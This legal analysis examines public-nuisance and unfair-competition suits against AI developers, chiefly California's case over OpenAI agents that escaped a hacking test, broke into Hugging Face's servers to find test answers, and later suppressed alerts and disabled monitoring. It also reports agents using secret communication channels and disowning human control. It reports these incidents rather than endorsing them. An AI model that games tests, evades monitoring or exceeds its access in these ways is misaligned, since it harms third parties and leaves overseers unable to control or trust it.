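Public officials avoid most of these problems in their own states' courts. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys sue in the name of the people, and only private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. San Francisco's city attorney used the law in 2024 against websites that made fake nude pictures of real women and girls, and could use it against a frontier developer in the same city. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' escapes.

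Florida Attorney General Uthmeier can sue over ChatGPT without claiming that it has hurt him or endangers him more than anyone else. His *Complaint* (2026), filed in a state circuit court in June, names Altman personally as well as several OpenAI companies. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy group EPIC, the state wants the judge to enforce its consumer protection law and find that the sale of ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance. In September Uthmeier also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November, according to the Hindustan Times. The eight states that sued in October want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values.

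Governments also need standing in federal court, and they can lose for the same reason as Hunt. On 30 April 2025 the United States sued Hawaii to stop it from suing oil companies over climate change, and Hawaii sued the companies the next day. The federal government predicted that Hawaii would use its case to regulate greenhouse gas emissions, but the judge saw the state's claims as being about deceptive marketing, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Helen Gillmor, who had dismissed the collider suit in 2008, dismissed the federal case for lack of standing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026).

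An attorney general who wants to act before a catastrophe therefore has good reason to stay in state court. The neighbour in Pittsburgh can ask her attorney general to sue, but she can't make him. If he does sue, he controls the case, and he can settle it for a fine and a promise of better parental controls without stopping the training run.

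## Can unsafe AI development be a public nuisance?

An attorney general who took up the Pittsburgh neighbour's case would need a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a private injury, and public nuisance comes closest. The government sues on behalf of the community and asks the court to end the danger. In England, according to IADC's *History of Public Nuisance*, an account by defence lawyers, only the Crown could bring such a claim, and judges could order the defendant to stop or to clear up but not to pay damages. The usual defendant had blocked a road or polluted a river. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of public nuisance.

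### What counts as a public nuisance

California's civil definition of a nuisance, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3479*, is close to the criminal one. It covers anything that harms health, offends the senses or stops people using their property freely, if it interferes with their "comfortable enjoyment" of life. Under section 3480 (reprinted in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*), a nuisance is public if it affects a whole neighbourhood or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time. Section 3494 lets authorised officials abate (end or clean up) a public nuisance. District attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys can all sue to abate one, according to Justia's *Code of Civil Procedure Section 731-736* (2010).

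The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". An interference may be unreasonable because it significantly affects public health or safety, or because a statute forbids the conduct. It may also be unreasonable because the conduct is continuing, or has lasting effects, and the defendant has reason to know that it significantly affects the public.

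Harming many people does not by itself violate a common right. In the Restatement's example, pollution that only stops a hundred landowners along a stream from using the water gives each of them a private complaint, but pollution that kills the fish in a river where anyone may fish is a public nuisance.

Californian jurors get a standard instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2003), under which the plaintiff has to prove that:

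- the defendant created a harmful condition or allowed it to exist;
- the condition affected a substantial number of people at the same time;
- it would reasonably annoy or disturb an ordinary person;
- the seriousness of the harm outweighs the social utility of the defendant's conduct;
- the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

A private plaintiff must also have suffered a different type of harm from the rest of the public. The neighbour would fail this requirement, because a model that killed everyone would harm her in the same way as everybody else. An attorney general doesn't have to meet it.

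Courts often decide nuisance cases by weighing the harm an activity causes against its usefulness. A foundry that keeps a town awake may have to stop hammering at night if it could do the same work by day, but an air ambulance that makes as much noise can probably keep flying.

### How the unfair competition law borrows other laws

California's case against OpenAI also relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). A plaintiff can win by proving that a business practice is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and needs to prove only one of the three.

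The state's Supreme Court explained in 1999 that the word "unlawful" lets the UCL "borrow" violations of other laws. A violation of almost any statute can support a UCL case, even if that statute gives the plaintiff no right to sue. In 1998 the court had let a campaign group sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, although only a criminal law banned those sales. Proposition 64 has since narrowed that route for private plaintiffs but not for public officials.

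An attorney general could base a civil claim on a criminal law, such as the state's hacking statute or Penal Code section 387 on concealed dangers, and would then have to meet only the civil standard of proof. He would still have to prove every element of the crime, including the mental element. If the hacking statute requires someone to have acted "knowingly", he would have to prove that a person had that knowledge.

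He can avoid that problem by arguing that a practice is unfair, which doesn't require a violation of any other law. Many judges decide unfairness by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the practice, much as they do in a nuisance case. This test is vague. In 1999, the state's Supreme Court called similar tests "too amorphous" for disputes between competing businesses, and the lower courts still disagree about which test to apply in consumer cases.

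A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to produce a customer who believed the false statement. A claim of fraudulent practice may be the easiest to prove against a developer that promised secure testing and didn't deliver it. But it would do little to prevent extinction, because a developer could comply by telling the truth, and one that publicly says its product might kill everyone hasn't deceived anyone about that danger.

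Only public officials can seek penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which are up to $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 escaped agents counted as one violation by each of OpenAI's two named companies, the maximum would be $400,000. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. The total was so high because the trial judge had counted each deceptive communication as a violation, and there were more than 240,000 of them.

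### Lead paint and opioids

Governments have tried for decades to use nuisance law against the makers of harmful products. Courts resisted at first. In 1994, a California appeal court rejected San Diego's nuisance claim against the manufacturers of asbestos building materials. *Public Nuisance at the Crossroads* (2013) quotes the judges' fear that nuisance would swallow "in one gulp the entire law of tort". The article adds that nuisance claims reportedly helped push the tobacco companies into settling in the late 1990s, and that more governments then took up the idea.

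The widest use of the doctrine in California was in a lawsuit over lead paint. Ten cities and counties sued the manufacturers, arguing that old paint in homes was still poisoning children. In 2014 a trial judge ordered three of them, ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams, to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and making them safe. An appeal court upheld most of his reasoning in November 2017.

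The companies argued that they had sold a lawful product and had lost control of it generations ago. The judges held them liable for helping to create the hazard, whether or not they still controlled the paint, because they had promoted it for use inside homes while actually knowing that it would endanger children. Selling lead paint or failing to warn about it would not have been enough. The judges also held that lead paint in homes interfered with a public right, because housing is a resource the whole community depends on.

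The appeal court limited the order to homes built before 1951, because the evidence of promotion did not extend past 1950. The trial court then reduced the fund to about $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

Oklahoma's Supreme Court took the opposite approach in November 2021, when it voted five to one to reverse a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. The trial judge had found the company's marketing of its opioid painkillers misleading and ordered it to pay the estimated cost of one year of the state's plan for dealing with addiction.

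The justices declined to extend Oklahoma's nuisance statute to products, although it covers acts that endanger "the comfort, repose, health, or safety of others", which seems broad enough for opioids. They said that Oklahoma courts had applied it for a century to crimes and conflicts over property. They reasoned that selling a product rarely violates a public right, because injuries to many patients are still private injuries. They also said that a manufacturer can't end a nuisance it no longer controls, that Johnson & Johnson had sold only about 3% of the state's prescription opioids, and that a company might remain liable forever. They asked whether sugar manufacturers would next be liable for obesity, and thought that the legislature should decide such questions.

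Business groups agree with Oklahoma. In *Taming the Litigation Monster*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Lin, Cox and colleagues (2022) complain that plaintiffs can now use nuisance against "virtually any perceived harm" from a lawful product. But California's courts have kept some limits. In 2005 an appeal court rejected several cities' nuisance and unfair competition claims against gun makers because the cities hadn't shown that the companies' sales practices caused the shootings. A developer whose customer used its model to make a weapon would rely heavily on that decision.

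The Oklahoma ruling is a weaker defence for a developer that loses control of a model during its own tests. The developer hasn't sold the model and runs it on its own computers, so it is the only party that can stop the danger. That is closer to a traditional nuisance, such as furnace smoke drifting onto neighbours' property, than the paint or opioid cases are. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the Oklahoma justices' objections about control and endless liability apply in full.

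### *People v. OpenAI*

Bonta filed his suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit arose from an incident that July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents running on those models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, and Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

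The state's main allegations are in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI gave its own account in a July report (OpenAI, 2026) and then in a longer one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The state and OpenAI agree on much of what happened.

| Subject | What California alleges | What OpenAI has said |
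|---|---|---|
| The break-in | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | Its models compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of its own research network |
| Safeguards | OpenAI deliberately removes them when it tests dangerous models | It reduced them for this test to measure the models' full hacking ability |
| Warning signs | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | One team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but leaders who handled a security problem on 5 July didn't understand what it meant |
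| Discovery | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | Its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and it made the connection the next day |
| Other escapes | OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | It has described a smaller number publicly |
| Openness | OpenAI misled the public about safety and stonewalled investigators | It has published detailed reports and cooperated with the state |

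The dispute about discovery is of limited importance because, even by OpenAI's account, the alarm came about a week after its agents had entered Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion on 16 July.

The figure of 80 incidents is the state's description of what OpenAI told it, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that it is higher than anything OpenAI has disclosed or outside researchers have found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are losses of control that the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, although Bonta made the others sound like attacks too when he called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

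Bonta's UCL claim is that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. In the nuisance claim, he argues that unsafe development, training and testing endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

The state wants injunctions, the return of money OpenAI gained through unfair competition, surrender of the related profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The injunctions would require monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). No court had ruled on any of the claims by early December.

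A central question will be whether OpenAI knew about the hazard, as the lead paint companies did. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI's own review helps the state because it found that agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools during one of the training runs behind the model, and that the training had then rewarded this behaviour. The company would answer that it found the pattern only afterwards, with monitoring software it had improved by studying the incident. The agents had also used previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI will find it harder to explain the team that saw forbidden internet access in May, so the state will want to know who was on that team and whom they told.

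OpenAI hasn't yet filed its defence. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). There is some truth in that, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But it is a poor legal argument, because a factory can't excuse its smoke by showing that other factories produce smoke too. It also gives the state a reason to sue the other companies.

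### Past escapes as proof of a continuing condition

The break-in was over by the time Bonta sued, and a court can't abate something that has ended. The state therefore has to describe the nuisance as a condition that still exists.

Suppose a fireworks factory on the edge of a town has had eighty small fires in a few months, and nobody has died. Without suing over any particular fire, the town can argue that the factory's inability to keep flames away from gunpowder is the nuisance, and use the fires as evidence. Bonta's complaint similarly presents the July attack as a symptom of how OpenAI works, and the state says that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

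California's courts have accepted reasoning of this kind. In 1997 the state's Supreme Court upheld an injunction against members of a street gang that had taken over a small neighbourhood in San Jose. Past drug dealing, shootings and vandalism proved the nuisance, and the order banned the members from gathering there at all, which would otherwise have been legal. The lead paint judgment also didn't require proof of a sick child in each house. But in both cases people were already being harmed, by gang violence in San Jose and by lead dust that children were still swallowing.

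OpenAI would argue that it has already dealt with the danger. It shut down the internal model that drove the attack, tightened control over internet access, isolated its tests more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring. California evidence law generally stops a plaintiff from using such repairs to prove earlier fault, but OpenAI would want the judge to hear about them.

Bonta replies with evidence from after the repairs. According to the Associated Press, he cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that is right, each fix lasts only until the next model. The condition is then that the company's systems improve faster than its ability to watch them, and it exists even in a month without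 an escape.

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". The state can cite the phrase as an admission that worse could follow, while the company can cite it as evidence that it took the danger seriously and changed its methods.

### Would the argument reach extinction?

The state would have to persuade a judge that stealing the answers to a test could lead to killing eight billion people, much as a small fire in a fireworks factory can lead to an explosion. It has a reasonable start, since the theft and the extinction scenario both involve a system that gets out of its developer's control and pursues its own goal. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But cheating on a test doesn't show that the agents would try to hurt anybody, or that they could survive a determined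 effort to switch them off.

The record of past escapes can't settle how likely an escape is to cause a catastrophe. If each escape carried a 1 in 27 chance of catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that eighty escapes would all be harmless. Eighty harmless escapes therefore rule out only risks higher than roughly 1 in 27 per escape, and they are also consistent with no risk at all. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, another eighty escapes would carry a total risk of about 8%. Future escapes would also involve more capable models, so the state would need experts as well as a list of incidents.

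The word "injurious" in the Civil Code is another difficulty. A court might accept that a serious danger already interferes with people's enjoyment of life, because an ordinary person would be disturbed to learn of it. In 1996, California's Supreme Court considered a fear of this sort in a suit by a San Clemente couple, who were afraid that magnetic fields from the power lines next to their home would cause cancer. The state's utilities commission had found too little evidence to support a reasonable belief in the danger, and the court held that the couple had no nuisance claim.

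The couple in the power-line case lost because officials had studied the danger and found the fear unsupported. A developer would cite the case against anyone who fears extinction, but no Californian agency has made such a finding about AI, and the companies' own leaders share the fear. If a judge decided that the fear of extinction was reasonable, the case would support the state's argument.

Extinction fits public nuisance's requirement of a right common to the general public better than the July break-in does. OpenAI can argue that the attack wronged Hugging Face, which could bring its own suit, and, borrowing the reasoning of Oklahoma's justices, that a series of hacked companies is only a collection of private injuries. The state would answer that people now depend on the internet as they depend on roads. It would hardly have to argue that human survival is a common right, because survival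 of the species can't be divided into private interests.

Causation is also easier to prove than it was in Hunt's federal case against OpenAI, where the judge asked what use it would be to stop one company among several. In nuisance law, a defendant only has to be a substantial factor in creating the danger. The three paint companies had to pay although others had sold lead paint too, and nobody had to trace the paint in a particular house to a particular maker. Each of five companies with equal shares of the risk would probably be a substantial factor. A company with a share as small as Johnson & Johnson's 3% of Oklahoma's opioids would have a better chance of avoiding liability.

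The state's argument is weakest when a judge weighs the harm against the social utility. But Bonta praises what AI can do for medicine and the economy in his complaint, and he asks the court to weigh only unsafe testing, which has little value if OpenAI could run the same tests safely. OpenAI would reply that it has to test its models without safeguards to find out what they can do, and that the results protect the public. That defends the test, but not the holes in the environment where OpenAI ran it. The state seems to have the better argument on the July incident.

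An extinction case would be different if no safe method exists, because the judge would have to weigh the danger against everything that advanced AI might do for people. The lead paint companies could have sold paint made with zinc, and a laboratory can disconnect a test from the internet, but there is no safer version of the work if nobody knows how to control a model more capable than its makers. The company would cite benefits such as new cancer drugs. The state would answer that slower development would bring most of the same benefits later, but it would be asking one judge in San Francisco to decide how fast a whole industry should go. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to decide a much smaller policy question.

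Bonta hasn't asked for OpenAI to stop training more capable models. An order for monitoring and sealed test environments would let the training continue, provided OpenAI watched the models properly. Florida has asked for a halt to new models without outside oversight. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from the nonprofits in San Francisco, also opens with a list of escapes. The nonprofits want to block the development of the most advanced models altogether, and they rely only on the UCL.

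## Would a court order a company to stop building more capable models?

Florida, eight other states and four nonprofits have asked judges to limit which models AI companies may build next. California's attorney general has made the narrower request that OpenAI test its models more safely. No ruling on any of these requests had been reported by early December 2026. To get these orders, the plaintiffs must persuade a judge to forbid something the companies haven't yet done, because of a harm that hasn't yet happened.

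### Harm that has not happened yet

Judges can stop a nuisance before it starts, but they have been wary of doing so. In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), an English paper maker asked a judge to stop an alkali works from piling chemical waste beside the river that supplied his mill. The waste would take years to start leaking. The judge refused, partly because somebody might find a way to make it harmless before it leaked.

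An AI developer could say the same about a method of controlling advanced models. But the paper maker could return to court once the waste began to leak, which would be impossible after an extinction.

American lawyers call this kind of claim anticipatory nuisance. The leading modern case concerned a landfill for toxic chemicals that SCA Services opened in 1976 in and beside Wilsonville, an Illinois village. The state's environmental agency had given the company permits, but the site lay above an abandoned coal mine. The village's experts testified that the ground could sink and crack the trenches, and that the chemicals could leak or explode. The company's experts disagreed. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste.

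The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste landfill in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) because it was highly probable that the site would cause substantial harm. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought the rule was incomplete. He wrote in a concurrence that a judge should require less probability when the possible harm is severe, and more when it is mild. His opinion would help someone seeking an order against an AI developer over extinction risk, but it doesn't bind other judges, and developers will quote the majority's "highly probable" standard.

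In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), an appeals court ordered a company to stop dumping waste even though the judges accepted that harm was not more likely than not. Reserve Mining processed iron ore in Minnesota and dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, and some of them reached Duluth's tap water. A trial judge closed the plant in April 1974, but the appeals court let it reopen within days. The court based its 1975 order on the federal water pollution law, which covered discharges "endangering" health, and on evidence that gave rise to a reasonable medical concern.

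They also gave the company reasonable time to move its waste onto land, partly because closing the plant would have put about 3,000 people out of work. The dumping ended in 1980. A judge who found the case against an AI company just as worrying might similarly let the work continue but set a deadline for better safeguards.

### What a 1% chance is worth

This table uses invented figures to show how much difference Ryan's idea could make. It assumes a judge using a sliding scale multiplies the chance of harm by its size, and stops the activity if the result is more than the order would cost. Ryan didn't propose a formula, but this is the simplest version of his idea.

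| Danger | Chance | Loss if it happens | Chance times loss | Cost of the order | "More likely than not" rule | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tank that may leak into a field | 60% | $1 million | $600,000 | $5 million | Stop it | Allow it |
| A landfill that may poison a town's water | 5% | $2 billion | $100 million | $5 million | Allow it | Stop it |
| AI development that may cause extinction | 1% | $83 quadrillion | $830 trillion | $1 trillion | Allow it | Stop it |

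The last row uses a value of $10 million for each of 8.3 billion lives and the assumption that a freeze would cost $1 trillion and remove the whole risk. Under the "more likely than not" rule, the judge allows the work when the chance of extinction is 1%, and would still allow it at 40%, which is hard to defend.

The sliding scale has the opposite problem, because on these figures it justifies a freeze whenever the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 83,000, and no developer could prove that a new kind of model is safer than that. The people who sued over the Large Hadron Collider could have used the same arithmetic. A judge therefore needs some evidence of a real danger before weighing that danger. The Illinois judges had evidence of a coal mine under the landfill, and the Minnesota judges had studies of workers who had breathed asbestos. A plaintiff suing an AI developer has the record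 of escapes and the companies' own warnings, but no count of past extinctions to support the 1%.

Plaintiffs can partly avoid this problem by asking the judge to prevent a more likely harm. If a developer's agents had a 10% chance each month of breaking into somebody's computers, the chance of at least one break-in within a year would be 72%, which would satisfy even the stricter rule. But an injunction is supposed to fit the harm the plaintiff has proved. Sealed test environments and better monitoring could prevent break-ins, so a judge who had heard only about break-ins would have little reason to order a freeze.

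### Orders before trial

A case this large could take years to reach trial, so the plaintiffs need a preliminary injunction (Florida calls it a temporary one), which lasts until the judge decides the case. In federal court, a plaintiff has to show that:

- she is likely to win;
- she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships favours her;
- the order would be in the public interest.

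In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar because it could injure whales. An appeals court had said that a possibility of irreparable harm could be enough for a preliminary injunction, but the Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely. The Court also gave great weight to the Navy's need to train sailors to find enemy submarines. AI companies would cite both parts of the decision, since a 1% risk isn't "likely" and the government wants to stay ahead of China.

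All the pending requests are in state courts, which have their own tests. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. So a plaintiff with only a 30% chance of winning might still get an order if refusing it could be disastrous. But she needs some chance of winning, so the size of the danger doesn't help her if no law forbids what the company is doing.

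Private plaintiffs in California face a serious obstacle because they must post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. If a freeze cost each of five companies $1 billion a month, a bond covering six months would come to $30 billion. The judge could set a much lower figure, but the companies would fight it. California's own government is exempt from the bond requirement, and a Florida judge can excuse that state from posting one.

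An appeal could also suspend the order. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires the defendant to do something new, but not one that forbids a change. An order to stop building more capable models might therefore take effect at once, while an order to install better monitoring was suspended until the appeal ended. The parties would dispute which kind of injunction the court had issued.

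### Florida's request

Florida's June 2026 suit mainly concerns ChatGPT's users. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's carelessness helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and addicted children to a tool that "feigns human compassion". The claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, unfair trade practices and public nuisance. Although the complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim, OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

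On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI models without guardrails and approval from an independent third party. The other five orders he requested are closer to the June complaint. They include keeping minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stopping OpenAI from calling it safe.

Uthmeier's main evidence on new models came from OpenAI. The week before, Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that "broader interventions are required". Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board, had said that OpenAI wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

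*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's lawyers called this "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it". They added that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", like Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

That is a good point, but OpenAI has a fair answer. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* quotes its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". Supporting a rule for the whole industry doesn't commit OpenAI to following it alone. Altman's statement to the Security Council is harder to explain away, because it was about what OpenAI should do regardless of its rivals. If OpenAI must make an extremely strong case for safety, Florida can ask why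 OpenAI should also decide whether that case is strong enough.

On 25 September, three days before Uthmeier filed, OpenAI said it had stopped training its most capable models and running them with tools after an agent slipped through a gap in its isolated training environment and reached a public chatbot. This was the company's second pause in less than three months, and Pusateri said the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

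OpenAI can argue that its voluntary pause makes a court order unnecessary. But courts don't generally let a defendant defeat a case by stopping for a while, since it could start again as soon as the case ended, and OpenAI had openly said that it meant to resume. The pause also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that pausing would cause it intolerable harm.

Uthmeier argues that under Florida's consumer protection law he needs to show only a "clear legal right" to an injunction, which he can do by showing that he will probably win. He would then not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. His bigger difficulty is connecting his claims to this particular order. A finding that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT would much more clearly justify an order about advertising or children than one controlling training runs for models that no one in Florida has used.

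Uthmeier might do better by comparing his request to a dispute over genetically engineered bacteria. In May 1984 a federal judge halted one of the first planned releases of such bacteria into the open air, on a potato field in California, because the National Institutes of Health hadn't properly studied the environmental risks. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), an appeals court upheld the ban on that experiment but lifted a wider one. Researchers ran the experiment in 1987. The judges only had to decide whether the agency had studied the risks properly, not estimate the chance of a disaster. Florida's judge could likewise leave the question of safety to the independent reviewer. However, a federal statute required that study, and Uthmeier has no statute requiring OpenAI to get its models approved.

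The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to the Hindustan Times.

### The nonprofits' request

Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the nonprofits' suit on 12 November. The defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits say that five practices break California's unfair competition law:

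- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing artificial general intelligence, which matches people at most mental work, or superintelligence, which surpasses them;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The hacking claim has the clearest legal basis, because California already forbids unauthorised access to computers. The claims about self-improvement and superintelligence are much harder to argue, since no statute bans either. Athrappully (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on three state policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computer systems from intruders. The companies would reply that the first of these policies supports developing frontier AI.

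Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs rely on incidents and admissions as evidence. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, they describe AI agents that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They quote Elon Musk comparing AI development to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They agree with the companies' warnings in general, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

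The incidents show that the systems do things their makers didn't ask for, and the admissions show that the makers take the danger seriously. But neither shows how an incident like a stolen password could lead to extinction. The nonprofits will need expert witnesses to explain that link, and the companies' own researchers may be the best ones available.

The nonprofits want an immediate injunction that would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully. California's statute helps them because it lets a judge enjoin anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and several of the defendants have announced that they are trying to build superintelligence.

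A California judge has already used the unfair competition law to order a large change in an industry before trial. In August 2020, a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their drivers as independent contractors. The companies threatened to shut down in the state. An appeals court paused the order, then upheld it that October, reasoning that a company isn't seriously harmed by having to obey the law. Voters exempted the companies two weeks later. But the state's lawyers were enforcing a statute the legislature had just passed defining who counted as an employee, while the nonprofits are asking a judge to find a rule against superintelligence in laws that don't mention it.

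Bot Mutiny found no response from any defendant by 13 November, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

### The eight states' request

Eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October want courts to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can guarantee that the models stay aligned with human values, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety*. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Most of the states' allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on teenagers and vulnerable adults.

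In August 2026, attorneys general had already told OpenAI that its failure to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). One of the October complaints alleges that the public has already suffered "irreparable harm", and lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" alongside deaths and cyberattacks, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. The references to imminent risk and irreparable harm follow the legal tests for an injunction. By treating the threat of collapse as a harm the public has already suffered, the complaint avoids the question of how likely collapse is, and a judge may not accept this.

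Kansas makes the most specific allegations about loss of control. Its attorney general, Kris Kobach, says OpenAI has admitted that some of its agents developed secret ways of communicating and wrote themselves instructions declaring that they no longer answered to "corporations or governments". Such an admission would bear directly on whether OpenAI can keep a self-improving model under control.

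Even with its exception for aligned models, the request may amount to a ban. Nobody can guarantee today that a model more capable than its makers will share human values, and the states don't name anyone who could certify it. "Self-improving" is also vague. OpenAI might say that a model that writes some of its successor's training code is an ordinary programming tool, while the states would say that this is how self-improvement begins.

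The three requests differ in what would end the ban.

| | Florida | Eight states | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX |
| What they may not build | Any new model | Self-improving models | Anything more capable than each company's best current model |
| What would lift the ban | Independent guardrails and approval | A guarantee of alignment with human values | No stated condition reported |
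| Position in early December 2026 | Motion pending | No ruling reported | No ruling reported |

Florida's version is the easiest for a judge to grant, because OpenAI would know what it had to do to get back to work.

### Can a state judge stop a training run elsewhere?

A judge in Highlands County has power over OpenAI, a San Francisco company, because it does business in Florida, where ChatGPT has millions of users. That supports an order about what OpenAI sells to Floridians, but it is a weaker basis for an order about training runs in data centres outside the state. Also, an injunction under Florida's consumer protection law is "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that it would have force outside Florida.

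Uthmeier could reply that an injunction binds the company itself, so a judge with power over OpenAI can restrict what it does anywhere. He could also ask for a narrower order. Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) interprets the motion as a ban on releasing future models in Florida until OpenAI meets the conditions, with existing models staying available. Being unable to release new models in a state of more than 23 million people would hurt OpenAI's sales. But OpenAI could keep training models, and one that escaped could reach Florida without being released there.

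California's courts are better placed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, so a judge there can order them to stop a training run in Texas or Ohio and fine them if they disobey. SpaceX is based in Texas and would have more grounds to contest a California court's authority. A company could try to move its research to a foreign affiliate. Injunctions generally cover people who knowingly help a defendant to evade them, but a judge in San Francisco would find it hard to inspect a data centre in the Persian Gulf.

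### What counts as "more capable"?

A court can punish a company for disobeying an injunction only if the order makes clear what the company may not do. If the company's next model wrote better software than its current one but did worse at chemistry, a judge would need a rule for deciding whether it was more capable. Other cases are harder because developers can make an existing model more capable without training a new one, by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer.

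A company could also break the order before anyone knew, because nobody can tell exactly how capable a model will be until it is at least partly trained. The judge could instead limit something the company can count in advance, such as the computing power used in a training run. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already uses this measure, covering models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

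A fixed limit on computing power goes out of date as methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a company could stay within the limit two years later and build a model that would have needed eight times the limit when the judge signed the order. A workable order would probably combine a limit on computing power with regular tests during training, and let either side ask the judge to adjust it.

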